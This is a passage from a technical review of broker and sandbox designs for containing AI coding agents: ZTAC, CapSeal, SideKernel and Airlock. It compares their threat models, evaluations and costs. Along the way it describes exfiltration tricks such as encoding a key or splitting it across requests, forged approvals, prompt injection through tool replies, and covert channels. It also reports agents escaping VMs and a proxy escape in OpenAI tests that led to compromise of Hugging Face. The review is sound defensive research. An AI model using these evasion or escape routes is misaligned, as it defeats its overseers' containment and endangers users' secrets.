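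The broker made the same decisions in this configuration as in the full system, but an ordinary process running under the user's account could act without requesting one, so mediation was incomplete. The edited approvals show that the broker also failed Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof. Wang's prototype has a similar weakness, because it keeps its secret key in a file that the agent's account can read.

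With the agent's own sandbox in place, nine of the ten attacks failed outright. The tenth, the forged approval, also failed, but the experiment counted it as held because the git commit it was meant to approve was still waiting for a reviewer.

The direct attacks assume an attacker who has taken over the program itself, perhaps through a flaw in it or a malicious extension. A successful prompt injection isn't enough, because in Claude Code an injected model still has to go through the program's permission checks to use a built-in tool. A user who considers such a takeover unlikely would gain less from the extra sandbox.

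### Secrets sent to an allowed destination

The two attacks that still succeeded sent an access key to a server on the allowlist. The broker searches outgoing requests for the usual key formats, so it caught a key sent in plain form. It missed a key in a different encoding and one that the agent split across two requests. Commey included both to show the limits of ZTAC's protection, and doesn't claim that a better list of patterns would solve the problem.

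Singh and Srinivasa put the underlying point as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". They gave an agent tasks such as uploading a status report, with hidden instructions in some runs to send a secret to the same service. The agent's sandbox had no network access, but in some setups a program outside it delivered requests to approved services. Their larger experiment compared these setups, among others:

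| Setup | Attack runs with harm | Harmless runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox, and a broker that checks the destination | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, and a search for lines from secret files | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The broker made the uploads possible, but it also let secrets out with them. Searching for complete lines from the secret files stopped two of the four leaks without disrupting the harmless tasks. The other two came from repeated runs of one task, in which the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line.

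A stricter rule can work if the permitted message is known in advance. In a further test, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only a few exact versions of a status message. This blocked both attacks but also both legitimate reports, which wrote a line break differently. When the broker accepted equivalent forms, both reports got through and both attacks still failed. That test had only four runs and one permitted message. A free-text bug report can't be checked this way, because nobody can list its acceptable versions beforehand. All the experiments used one small set of tasks and a single model, and none included an attacker who adapted to the defences.

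Commey suggests two ways to close the gap. One is to track sensitive data from the moment the agent reads it, so the broker can refuse any request that depends on it. The other is to give no cell both secrets and a way to send them out, much as Sandlock's separate stages do. ZTAC can give each cell different tools, but all cells on a broker share the same allowed destinations, so this separation may require several brokers.

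Even then, an agent has to send text to its language model. The attack on Claude Cowork used that connection, and ZTAC would probably have allowed it, because its destination rules check the host and port but not whose account the request uses. The log may not reveal such a theft either. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool reply leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

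### What the agent can no longer do

Commey tested 46 ordinary operations, such as editing files, running tests, making git commits and sending web requests. ZTAC completed 43 of them, with eight approval prompts, all accepted by a simulated reviewer. The three failures were starting one program from another, creating a Python virtual environment, and having a Python script read the project's file of passwords. The simpler designs completed all 46. The operations were chosen to cover different features, so the rate of eight prompts in 46 operations doesn't predict how often a developer would see a prompt.

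ZTAC did worse on whole workflows, completing four of seven, including one where the agent added a feature, tested it and committed it to git. It failed on a virtual environment, a build that started other programs, and a git commit that included every changed file without staging them first. The agent can easily work around the last failure by staging the files and then asking for approval. The other two are more serious, since build tools routinely start other programs. Commey acknowledges that the ban is blunt, but lifting it safely would require a guarantee that every program has ended before the broker handles the next request.

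A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds. Authentication takes about 3.6 of those, mostly to save the random number to disk, while resolving the request and applying the policy take only 0.012. Starting a program adds more delay. A short Python program took 26.4 milliseconds with ZTAC and 8.0 without it. These delays are small compared with the time a model takes to reply.

Reading many files separately through the broker is slow. The broker handles about 200 small reads a second from one agent, so reading 10,000 files this way would take about 50 seconds. A script running in its own sandbox could read most of them faster. The broker also handles only one request at a time, even with several agents connected, so one agent's long test run makes the others wait.

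### Flaws in the broker and gaps in the evidence

While building the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself that the existing attacks had missed. Seven were gaps between a name and an object, the very problem ZTAC was meant to solve:

- Approvals to read a file stayed valid after its name led to a different file.
- Approvals for git commits stayed valid after the staged changes were different.
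- The broker checked a complete path but didn't protect every part of it from changing before use.
- The sandbox protected the files in a directory but not the directory's name.
- A rule missed a new file whose name used different capitalization.
- Part of a file's name could become an instruction in the sandbox profile.
- A program could read a protected file through a second name.

The eighth was an ordinary bug that broke git's display of changes. Commey fixed all eight before the final measurements and added tests for them.

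Commey deserves credit for reporting these flaws, but they weaken the headline result. Commey was looking for exactly this kind of mistake and still made it seven times in a program of about 3,200 lines, not counting libraries. The score of 2 out of 74 covers only attacks that Commey already knew about when the final version was tested. Extending the set of attacks kept turning up new cases, and there is little reason to think the last one has been found. The code and attacks are public, so other researchers can look for more.

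Commey is the paper's only author and designed both the defence and the attacks, with help from Claude and Codex. The test project was small, and the command sandbox approximated those in real products. No off-the-shelf agent ran in a cell. To run one there, a developer would have to replace its tools with requests to the broker. Nobody has measured how well a model works when the broker refuses so many routine operations.

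The protection against races also assumes that nothing outside ZTAC changes the project during a request. A developer who saves a file from an editor during a request breaks that assumption. For reads, the broker still compares inode numbers, but a write takes two system calls, and another program could change the project between them.

ZTAC runs only on macOS, where it depends on a Seatbelt interface that Apple has marked as deprecated. On Linux, Landlock could confine the agent process, but it can't protect one file inside a directory that a program may otherwise use. A Linux version would need another way to enforce ZTAC's path rules on programs, such as a view of the project that omits the protected files, and Commey hasn't built one.

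## CapSeal: a broker that uses secrets on the agent's behalf

CapSeal's broker handles only actions that need a secret, such as calling a paid web service or logging in to a server, whereas ZTAC's broker has to carry out nearly everything the agent does, even reading the project's own files. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), published in April, presents the design and a Rust prototype that agents use through MCP tools.

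### Holding a key or requesting an action

Most keys for online services are bearer secrets, meaning the service accepts requests from anyone who presents the key. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that many agent frameworks guide developers to store these keys in unencrypted environment variables. Any command that inherits the variables can read them. If the hostile install script copies a key, the attacker can use it from another computer for anything it permits until somebody cancels it.

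Keeping the key elsewhere inside the sandbox doesn't solve the problem. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), code in some of the company's sandboxes could read a credential held there and impersonate the account that started the sandbox. A key can also spread once it enters the model's text. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation histories, logs, generated code and error messages among the places where it may end up.

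With CapSeal, the agent asks the broker to perform an action that needs a secret, and receives only the result. Suppose a GitHub token can both post comments and delete repositories. An agent that holds the token can do either, whereas an agent using CapSeal can be given temporary permission to do nothing but post comments in one repository. An attacker who controls the agent can still post harmful comments there, but can't steal the token or use it to delete anything.

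### One web request from start to finish

CapSeal calls a limited permission a capability. (This has nothing to do with Linux capabilities, the parts of an administrator's power.) Jin and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs to call a language model service:

1. The agent program connects to the broker through a Unix socket and registers a session. The broker asks the kernel which process is at the other end, so the agent can't simply claim to be another program.
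2. The agent requests a permission. It names the secret without knowing its value, and specifies the method (POST), the host, the path and the format of the request body.
3. The broker checks its policy, which may allow the permission, refuse it or require further approval. If the policy comes from a separate program that doesn't answer in time, the broker refuses.
4. The broker issues a handle, a reference to the permission that works only in this session. The handle has an expiry time and a limit on the number of uses.
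5. The agent sends the handle with the body of its request, a sequence number, a random number and the time. The broker uses these to reject copies of earlier requests.
6. The broker checks the method, host, path, size and headers, and then compares the body with the permitted format. If everything matches, it adds the key and sends the request.
7. The broker removes any credentials from the service's reply and returns the rest to the agent.
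8. The broker records the request and its decision in a log whose entries are chained together, as in ZTAC. The key doesn't appear in the log.
9. When the task is over, the broker can revoke the permission, and the handle stops working immediately.

In the sixth step, the broker also rejects authorization headers that the agent supplies. This could have stopped the attack on Claude Cowork, because CapSeal would have rejected a request with the attacker's key in a header, and any request it sent would have used the user's chosen account. But this helps only if the sandbox blocks every other way for the agent to reach the service.

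Checking the body's format can't restrict what a free-text field contains, and for a language model service, most of the body is free text.

### One action over SSH

Suppose the agent has to read the error log on a remote server. SSH, the usual way to run commands on another computer, can use a private key to log in. Developers often let a program on another machine use the key by forwarding their credential agent's socket. The program can then request a signature for any login the key allows.

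CapSeal runs the agent's command itself instead of forwarding the socket. The agent registers a session and requests a permission as before, but this permission specifies a server, a user name, the beginning of the allowed command, the number of arguments and the maximum output size. The broker checks the agent's command against these limits, connects to the server, runs the command and returns the output. It then records the use, and can revoke the permission as before.

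The permission also specifies the server's public key. Before running the command, the broker compares this key with the one the server presents. If an attacker has redirected the server's name to a different machine, the keys won't match and the broker won't run the command.

How much this restricts the agent depends on the command. Permission to run a program that prints one log file is narrow, but some programs can start others or write files if given the right arguments. The request that Jin and colleagues include from their own test permits commands that begin by starting SSH, so it shows little about how narrow a useful permission can be. Tools that expect a forwarded socket will also need changes, which Jin and colleagues accept in exchange for a clearer boundary.

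### What CapSeal leaves to the sandbox

CapSeal relies on something else to isolate the agent. Without a sandbox, an agent running under the developer's account can read any keys left in the home directory and may be able to interfere with the broker, as in the direct attacks on ZTAC.

The hostile install script can't steal a key that exists only in the broker. But if the script can connect to the broker's socket, it could register a session and request permissions for itself. The kernel identifies the process, but the policy still has to deny an install script the agent's permissions. CapSeal also doesn't stop the script from deleting files or leaving a handoff file, so it complements a sandbox but can't replace one.

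### What the evaluation measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines, B1 and B2, which gave the agent direct access to the secret. They describe the baselines only briefly. For both web requests and SSH, they tested a legitimate task, an attempt to reveal the secret and an attempt to use it outside its permitted scope. The tests ran against local servers with fixed prompts and scripted drivers.

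| Result | Web requests, B1 and B2 | Web requests, CapSeal | SSH, B1 and B2 | SSH, CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that revealed the secret | 100% for each | 0% | 0% for each | 0% |
| Attempts that misused the secret | 0% for each | 0% | 0% for each | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 100% for each | 100% | 100% for each | 100% |

The 95% confidence interval for the misuse results runs from 0 to 3.7%. This is a Wilson interval, and its upper limit is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84) when no attempt succeeds in *n* trials. An upper limit of 3.7% therefore implies about 100 trials for each combination of system and task.

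The systems differ in only one row, and only for web requests. That difference largely follows from the design, because a script can print a key only if it has received it. The result doesn't measure how often a real model would reveal a key.

The misuse results are more of a problem for the paper's argument, because no misuse succeeded in the baselines either. The test therefore can't show that CapSeal's limits on what the agent can do with the key prevented anything, and those limits should be its main advantage over hiding the key. A better test would use actions that succeed when the agent has the key and fail when it only has permission to use the key through CapSeal.

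The speed measurements are more informative. Jin and colleagues measured 500 requests for each system and protocol, and the delays CapSeal added were negligible. The median web request took 0.309 milliseconds with CapSeal and 0.160 without it, and the median SSH command took 7.678 milliseconds with CapSeal and 7.470 without it. The SSH figures exclude the time to set up the connection.

### What a broker for secrets or network access must get right

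A secret should go only to the service it belongs to, so the broker has to tie each secret to a destination. Aegis also limits secrets by method and path. The broker shouldn't rely on the model to identify the destination. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design for agent logins in which the program that runs the agent takes the destination from the live encrypted connection, and the model can't supply it.

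Kenney and colleagues tested this rule on a credential vault made by their own company, Corvic. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the program in the sandbox had no key. When the program contacted three services that repeat back whatever they receive, none returned a key, which indicates that the vault hadn't sent one. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but none covered redirects or changes to the address behind a host name.

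A redirect is a reply that tells the client to repeat its request at another address. If the broker follows it with the secret attached, whoever controls the redirect chooses who receives the secret. Commey's broker in ZTAC follows a redirect only if the agent could have reached the new address without approval, and it checks each further redirect the same way. A broker that adds secrets should also leave the secret out unless a rule allows sending it to the new address.

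The broker also has to connect to the address it checked, because the owner of a host name can change which address it points to. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a network guard that looks up the name once before connecting. It refuses addresses on the local machine, on private networks and at the cloud provider's metadata service unless a rule permits them. It then connects only to the verified addresses, as Wang and Zheng's Sandlock does.

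If several agents share a machine, the broker must know which one sent each request. Otherwise an agent with few permissions could use another agent's. Zhao therefore gives each Aegis sandbox on Linux its own random token. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare, instead runs a separate broker beside each agent. This uses more memory, but an attacker who takes over one broker doesn't get the credentials held by the others.

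A service may include the key in an error message, so CapSeal removes credentials from replies. The test with the repeating services didn't cover this case, because the vault had no reason to send them a key. Replies can also contain new secrets. A login request, for example, may return a session token that works almost as well as the password, and a search for the original secret won't find it. The safest choice is to keep requests that create tokens inside the broker.

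An approval should lapse when the configuration it was based on changes. A user who lets a tool send a key to one service hasn't agreed to whatever destinations the tool's next version lists, so the broker has to store the approved destinations and check the actual destination against them each time it uses the key. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs and adds their keys from outside, has enforced the approved destinations since version 0.55.0, according to PCQuest. The log should also record that the broker added a key, since an entry with only "connection allowed" won't help anyone trace a stolen key.

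### The broker as a target

A broker reads input that the agent controls and can do things that the agent can't. If a flaw lets the agent take over the broker or mislead it, the agent gains some or all of the broker's access without breaking the sandbox.

Three cases from 2026 involved this kind of failure:

- In July, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests reached the internet through a package proxy they were allowed to use, and went on to compromise parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.
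- In October, Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak*, reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering that could let an approved server pass data on to an unapproved one.
- On November 30, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, disclosed in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, that let an update to a previously approved agent configuration redirect a user's keys without a new approval.

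Only the first of the three is known to have led to a real intrusion. Researchers demonstrated the other two, and their reports described no attacks that had used them. The three also had different causes, so writing the broker in a language that prevents memory errors, as CapSeal does, wouldn't be enough, because a broker without memory errors can still omit a necessary check.

More detailed checks also give an attacker more code to target. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a broker for coding agents whose proxy reads the method, URL and body of each request. A proxy that only relays encrypted data doesn't interpret any of these. CapSeal's broker interprets requests, body formats and SSH commands, and handles replies from servers an attacker may control.

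An attacker who took over CapSeal's broker could use every secret the broker can unlock, connect wherever it can connect, and write false log entries from then on. A component's compromise domain is everything an attacker controls after taking it over. A broker with many secrets can have a larger compromise domain than an agent that holds only one or two keys.

Jin and colleagues suggest running the broker in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor protects from the rest of the machine. This would help if an attacker took over the operating system, but not if a malicious request exploited a flaw in the broker, because the flawed code would be inside the protected area.

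Ganesan's design replaces bearer secrets with private keys that secure hardware won't release. An attacker who took over the broker could use a key while in control but couldn't copy it. A person also signs a statement of what the agent may do, and the service checks each request against it, so a compromised broker shouldn't be able to expand the agent's permissions. Ganesan hasn't fully built the system, and it works best with services that support it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access that Ganesan's design builds on.

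### A narrow broker or many services

Anderson requires a monitor to be small enough to analyze completely, which favors a broker that does very little. A broker that can only post comments to one repository needs one kind of request and one token. Somebody could read all its code, and an attacker who took it over would gain little. Docker's *17,600 Actions* similarly advises exposing "the narrowest operation-specific interface" to keep a permitted service from becoming an escape path. Docker sells sandboxes, but this advice would apply to its own proxy too.

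The objection is that somebody would have to write and maintain a set of permitted operations for every service an agent uses, and a useful agent needs many. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security policies, gives them an allowlist of 205 domains adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. An agent would fail whenever a service's set was missing an operation it needed.

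Even a single service can be difficult to configure. In the tests by Kenney and colleagues, the vault put one key in a request header, but the service required it in the web address. The request failed safely, without revealing the key, but the agent couldn't do its work. A developer who keeps running into such failures may give the key directly to the agent.

A narrow broker also doesn't reduce what the token permits. Kenney and colleagues scored the risk from tokens with too much access at 20 out of 25 without their vault and 15 with it. The scores are their own judgement, but the reasoning is sound, because the service will accept anything the token allows if a request gets past the broker. If the service offers tokens with fewer permissions, the user should also use one.

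The number of domains probably overstates the difficulty, because downloading public packages and documentation usually needs no secret. A designer could use a general proxy for those downloads and build small, separate brokers for the few actions that need valuable keys, such as publishing a package or changing a live server. A flaw in the general proxy would then expose no keys.

The general proxy would still need protection, because it has internet access that the agent lacks. OpenAI reports that its controls balanced security against usefulness, since some tasks needed packages or web pages. It is now isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk agents can still reach. It is also adding a second layer of network limits outside the sandbox, so that one compromised service doesn't give an agent a way out.

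## Airlock: moving the broker to a separate virtual machine

In the designs described so far, the agent shares a kernel with the programs meant to contain it. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel can take over the broker, including its rules, secrets and log. Sandlock and ZTAC both assume that the kernel is sound.

Recent evidence makes that assumption harder to accept. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) found that models could break out of containers with known weaknesses in the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports, however, that they didn't solve the kernel-level cases. In July 2026, researchers used a Linux kernel flaw to get Claude Cowork's agent out of its local virtual machine, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*.

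InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that in later tests, ordinary virtual machines didn't reliably contain an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. Firecracker, which runs much simpler virtual machines, partly contained the agent but still had weaknesses. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "too much attack surface", meaning too much code that an attacker can reach.

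### What a microVM adds

A microVM gives the agent its own kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes one for running Claude Code on a Mac. When the developer types a command in a project folder, SideKernel starts a microVM with a stripped-down Linux kernel, shares the folder with it and opens a terminal inside.

Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and fully controls the microVM. To reach the Mac's kernel, the agent would still have to find a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the program on the Mac that runs the microVM. In a sandbox that shares the host's kernel, one flaw in that kernel can be enough for the agent to escape.

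SideKernel also keeps the user's Claude login outside the microVM. A small proxy on the Mac intercepts the agent's requests to Anthropic and adds the credential. The credential is inside the microVM only if the user first logs in there, in which case SideKernel copies it to the Mac's password store and deletes it from the microVM.

Prasakis designed SideKernel mainly for convenience. In an informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, only 26 were running them in a sandbox, even though a third of the group worked in security. Current and former sandbox users complained most about setting up their tools again, getting network ports to work and sharing files. SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of features that address these complaints, as many as Docker Sandboxes. The tests didn't measure whether an agent could escape, and SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review. Because SideKernel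 runs Linux, agents can't test native Mac applications in it.

### What the shared folder leaves exposed

The developer wants the agent to change the project, so SideKernel mounts the real folder as writable. Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in it. The hostile install script could delete a week of unfinished work there or leave a handoff file for the developer's editor. A separate kernel prevents neither, because the developer gave the agent this access. The Cowork escape also depended on a writable mount, but that one exposed the whole Mac.

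Mounting a copy-on-write clone, like the one in Aegis, would protect the original files until the commit.

Some of SideKernel's other conveniences create risks. When a program inside opens a network port, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac's localhost, so a malicious program can offer a service there. The developer can also save installed tools and settings for later sandboxes, but if the install script has tampered with a tool, the saved copy will include the tampering.

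The network controls are coarse. A switch blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's service, and turning the block off requires approval on the Mac. There is no allowlist for other sites, so an agent that needs a package registry must be given access to the whole internet. Even with the block on, the agent can reach Anthropic's service, which the attacker used to steal files from Cowork.

### Hardware-isolated virtual machines

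SideKernel's proxy runs on the host, so an agent that broke out of the microVM could attack the proxy. In *Airlock* (November 2026), Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft put the broker in a second virtual machine and use the processor to keep the two machines apart.

The host of an ordinary virtual machine can read and change the guest's memory. A hardware-isolated virtual machine, usually called a confidential virtual machine, prevents the host from accessing its private memory and processor state. The host still controls when the machine runs and how much memory it gets, so it can stop the machine.

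Airlock uses Arm's version of this technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). A small piece of trusted firmware controls which memory each virtual machine can use. It also provides attestation, a signed report of the software that a machine started with. A user can check this report before handing over any secrets. Attestation can't show that the software remains uncompromised later, or that the agent is honest.

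Jin and colleagues suggested similar protection for CapSeal's broker, but the broker's location matters more in Airlock because the main threat comes from the agent.

### Three places to put the broker

Abdollahi and colleagues compare three arrangements by their compromise domains. The table shows what an attacker controls after breaking the agent's isolation, and what an attacker who already controls the host can reach.

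| Where the broker runs | After the agent breaks its isolation | After an attacker takes over the host |
|---|---|---|
| On the host, with host software isolating the agent | The broker, and probably the rest of the host | Both agent and broker |
| In the same hardware-isolated virtual machine as the agent | The broker, with its policy, secrets and log | Neither, though the host can stop both |
| In its own hardware-isolated virtual machine | The agent's virtual machine only | Neither, though the host can stop both |

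SideKernel belongs in the first row, although its agent has to get through a virtual machine monitor to reach the host. The second arrangement protects the broker from a dishonest cloud provider, but the agent and the broker share a kernel again, so one kernel flaw exposes every secret the broker holds.

Airlock uses the third arrangement. The agent and its tools run in one virtual machine, here called the agent VM, and the broker runs in another, the Airlock VM. An attacker who takes over the agent VM's kernel still has to send every file and network request to the Airlock VM.

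### OpenShell's parts

Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock from OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents under a policy. It has four main parts:

- The gateway is where the user creates agents and supplies their policies and credentials.
- The supervisor decides on network requests, adds credentials and makes the real connections. It does most of what this reference calls the broker's work.
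- A small process in the sandbox starts the agent, applies Landlock rules to it and forwards its network calls to the supervisor. OpenShell calls this process the "broker", but it is only an in-sandbox relay and doesn't make the policy decisions.
- The compute driver sets up the sandbox and the supervisor.

NVIDIA advertises that OpenShell enforces policy outside the agent process, where the model's output can't influence it. But a process boundary doesn't necessarily protect the supervisor from an attack on the kernel. According to a May 2026 copy of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside every sandbox. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a later layout in which it runs separately, for example in its own container. Airlock moves the supervisor, gateway and compute driver into the Airlock VM and leaves the relay with the agent.

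### One file access

When the agent opens a file in its project, Landlock, running inside the agent VM, first checks the path. An attacker who controls that VM's kernel can skip this check, so Airlock's guarantee depends on the steps after it.

The agent VM has no disk of its own and gets its whole filesystem from the Airlock VM through a virtual device. The agent VM's kernel writes each filesystem request into memory that only the two VMs share, and the firmware signals the Airlock VM without involving the host.

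A program in the Airlock VM passes the request to a policy engine, which has a list of the paths that each account may read or write. If the engine allows the request, the program finds the file within the directory set aside for the agent, without following any symbolic link out of it. It then opens the file and returns the result through the shared memory. The engine fixes the agent's rights to the file when it is opened, as an ordinary kernel does. After that, the agent VM can use its own cache to reread data it has already received, which avoids many trips between the machines.

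The same user policy produces both the Landlock rules and the rules in the Airlock VM. The Airlock rules can also restrict the relay and every other process in the agent VM, which Landlock doesn't cover.

However, the engine's decisions depend partly on which account made a request, and the agent VM's kernel supplies that information. The user's file policy applies to the sandbox's account, while separate built-in rules cover the VM's administrator account. An attacker who controls the kernel could presumably label a request as the administrator's, so that only the built-in rules would apply. Abdollahi and colleagues claim that file policies stay effective after a full compromise of the agent VM, but they don't discuss false labels in their security analysis. Keeping a confidential file out of the agent's directory would be safer than relying on a rule for one account.

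The shared memory also allows check-to-use races, because the agent VM can change a request while the Airlock VM is processing it. The broker therefore has to work from its own copy of the request, as Sandlock's broker does with network addresses. The threat model includes tampering with shared memory but assumes that the Airlock VM's software handles it correctly.

### One network request

Now suppose the agent sends a web request to its model provider:

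1. The agent tries to open a connection. A seccomp filter intercepts the call and passes it to the relay.
2. The relay forwards it to the supervisor through a second virtual device, which carries socket traffic between the machines.
3. The supervisor checks the destination and the HTTP method against the user's network policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens a connection from the Airlock VM's own network card.
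5. The agent has only fake credentials. The supervisor replaces them with the real ones if the policy permits that for this destination.
6. The supervisor passes data back and forth until the connection ends.

The filter and the relay help ordinary programs reach the network, as the proxy variables do in Claude Code. An attacker who disables them gains nothing, because the agent VM has no network card. An attacker who took over the relay could invent requests, but the supervisor would check them like any others.

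The paper describes no check of whose key a request carries, so Airlock, like ZTAC, might not have stopped the Cowork attack.

### A log that survives the broker

Airlock keeps a copy of its log outside the Airlock VM, in Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. A new HTTPS connection waits until the service has stored its record. Airlock sends records of file accesses in batches, by default every two seconds, so the agent doesn't have to wait for them.

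An attacker who takes over the Airlock VM can erase only the log entries from the last few seconds, which may include file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests. The attacker can also write false entries after the takeover. ZTAC and CapSeal offer no comparable protection if an attacker takes over their brokers.

Each entry can hold only 8 KiB. If a batch doesn't fit, the entry gives the number of records left out and a hash that covers them. An attacker who deletes the local copies can therefore destroy the contents of the omitted records, but not the evidence that they existed. The log also combines the reads and writes of an open file into one record and doesn't store what the agent sent over the network.

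The records are linked to the attestation report, so an outsider can check which software and policy produced them. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website checking that a request came from an agent under a known policy. But the user has to let a cloud service store details of what the agent does, and new HTTPS connections can't open while that service is unavailable.

### What the prototype costs

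According to the paper's summary, file performance and short-message latency are less than 15% worse than with a single virtual machine that holds both agent and broker, and network bandwidth falls by half or more. The detailed results are more mixed.

| Measurement | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 118% slower |
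| Socket throughput | 51–70% lower |
| Small writes directly to disk | 14% higher latency, 13% lower throughput |
| Reads already in the agent VM's cache | Within 1% |
| Small writes, each forced to disk before the next | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the latency |
| Complete agent task | 7% longer |

The 15% figure for files excludes writes that a program forces to disk, as databases do, so the delay could be noticeable when an agent tests database code. The lower socket throughput may matter less, because even the slowest transfer between the machines, at 4.1 gigabits a second, was faster than the test board's 2.5-gigabit network card.

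The last row comes from 12 tasks, which the agent OpenClaw ran six times in each configuration. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Waiting for the model took over 70% of that time, which hides much of Airlock's overhead. Time spent on local work, such as running commands and handling files, rose by 33%. Sending records to the ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mostly because each new HTTPS connection waited about a quarter of a second.

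These averages are rough, because the agent didn't take the same steps each time. For example, Airlock was 4% faster on disk-heavy tasks, mainly because the agent took fewer steps. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

All the speed measurements come from a Radxa development board whose processor lacks CCA, Arm's isolation hardware. The board runs software that imitates CCA, and tests on a separate emulator confirmed that the functions worked. Abdollahi and colleagues write that no commercial processor with CCA was available at the time, and they call their results a best-effort approximation. They expect real hardware to be faster, partly because it should deliver signals from devices without going through the host.

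The tests therefore can't show how well the hardware isolation resists attack. The paper supports its security claims with an analysis of the design and reports no attempts to break out.

### What Airlock guarantees

Airlock's guarantees assume that the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock VM are sound. If they are, the Airlock VM still checks file and network requests after an attacker takes over the agent VM. The attacker can't read the stored credentials directly or alter earlier log entries. The host can't read or alter what passes between the two machines.

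Airlock also provides a weaker guarantee if an agent finds another route to the network. The agent could then ignore the user's network policy, but it still wouldn't have the credentials in the Airlock VM.

Several things are outside these guarantees:

- An agent can misuse a service that the policy allows, for example by publishing private data on a permitted website.
- The agent's work can be wrong or harmful, because Airlock doesn't judge its content.
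- The host can stop or delay either machine.
- An attacker with physical access, or with a flaw in the processor or firmware, may defeat the isolation.
- The agent may communicate through a covert channel, a route that nobody designed for communication.

A covert channel needs a cooperating program at the other end. The agent VM still contacts the host when it reads certain device settings, and a program on the host could read a message from the values or timing of those contacts. The agent VM and that program could also signal each other by competing for a shared part of the processor. Airlock closes the easiest covert channel by removing the memory that the agent VM would normally share with the host, but a patient attacker might still leak something as short as a key.

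In case a permitted service repeats a credential in its reply, Abdollahi and colleagues recommend credentials that work only for their holder.

### Whether the added strength is worth it

Airlock reduces the amount of software the agent can attack directly, but the trusted part is still large. By the paper's count, the new code in the firmware and the Airlock VM's own programs total about 9,500 lines. The Airlock VM also runs OpenShell's supervisor and gateway and a complete Linux kernel. This is too much code to meet Anderson's goal of a monitor small enough to analyze completely.

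The agent can't make system calls to the Airlock VM's kernel, as it could if the agent and the broker shared a kernel. It has to attack through the two virtual devices and the programs behind them, which is much harder. However, the Airlock VM's kernel processes the socket traffic by default, because that is faster. A flaw in the code that does this could give the agent control of the kernel, and therefore of the policy and every credential. Processing the traffic in an ordinary program would be somewhat slower but might limit the damage.

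Separate machines also can't correct a broker that approves the wrong request, as in the failures described in the section on CapSeal.

Airlock also gives only partial protection on a developer's own computer. The agent VM, like any virtual machine, isolates the agent from processes running as the same user. But if the agent broke out to the host, it could read any private keys and personal files there, and Airlock would protect only what was inside the Airlock VM. This would matter less on a rented server that holds nothing else of the user's.

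Hardware is a bigger obstacle for now. Abdollahi and colleagues say NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt processors are suitable, but Airlock hasn't run on either. Intel and AMD sell processors with similar isolation, but supporting them would require changes that depend on the manufacturers, and AMD's design is harder to adapt.

For a developer mainly worried about malicious packages, a microVM with a cloned project, a short allowlist and no stored keys is a more practical choice, and most of the parts already exist. Airlock makes more sense for an organization that runs agents capable of finding new kernel flaws. For that organization, tasks taking 7–11% longer would be an acceptable tradeoff if the isolation works as well on real hardware as it does in the design.
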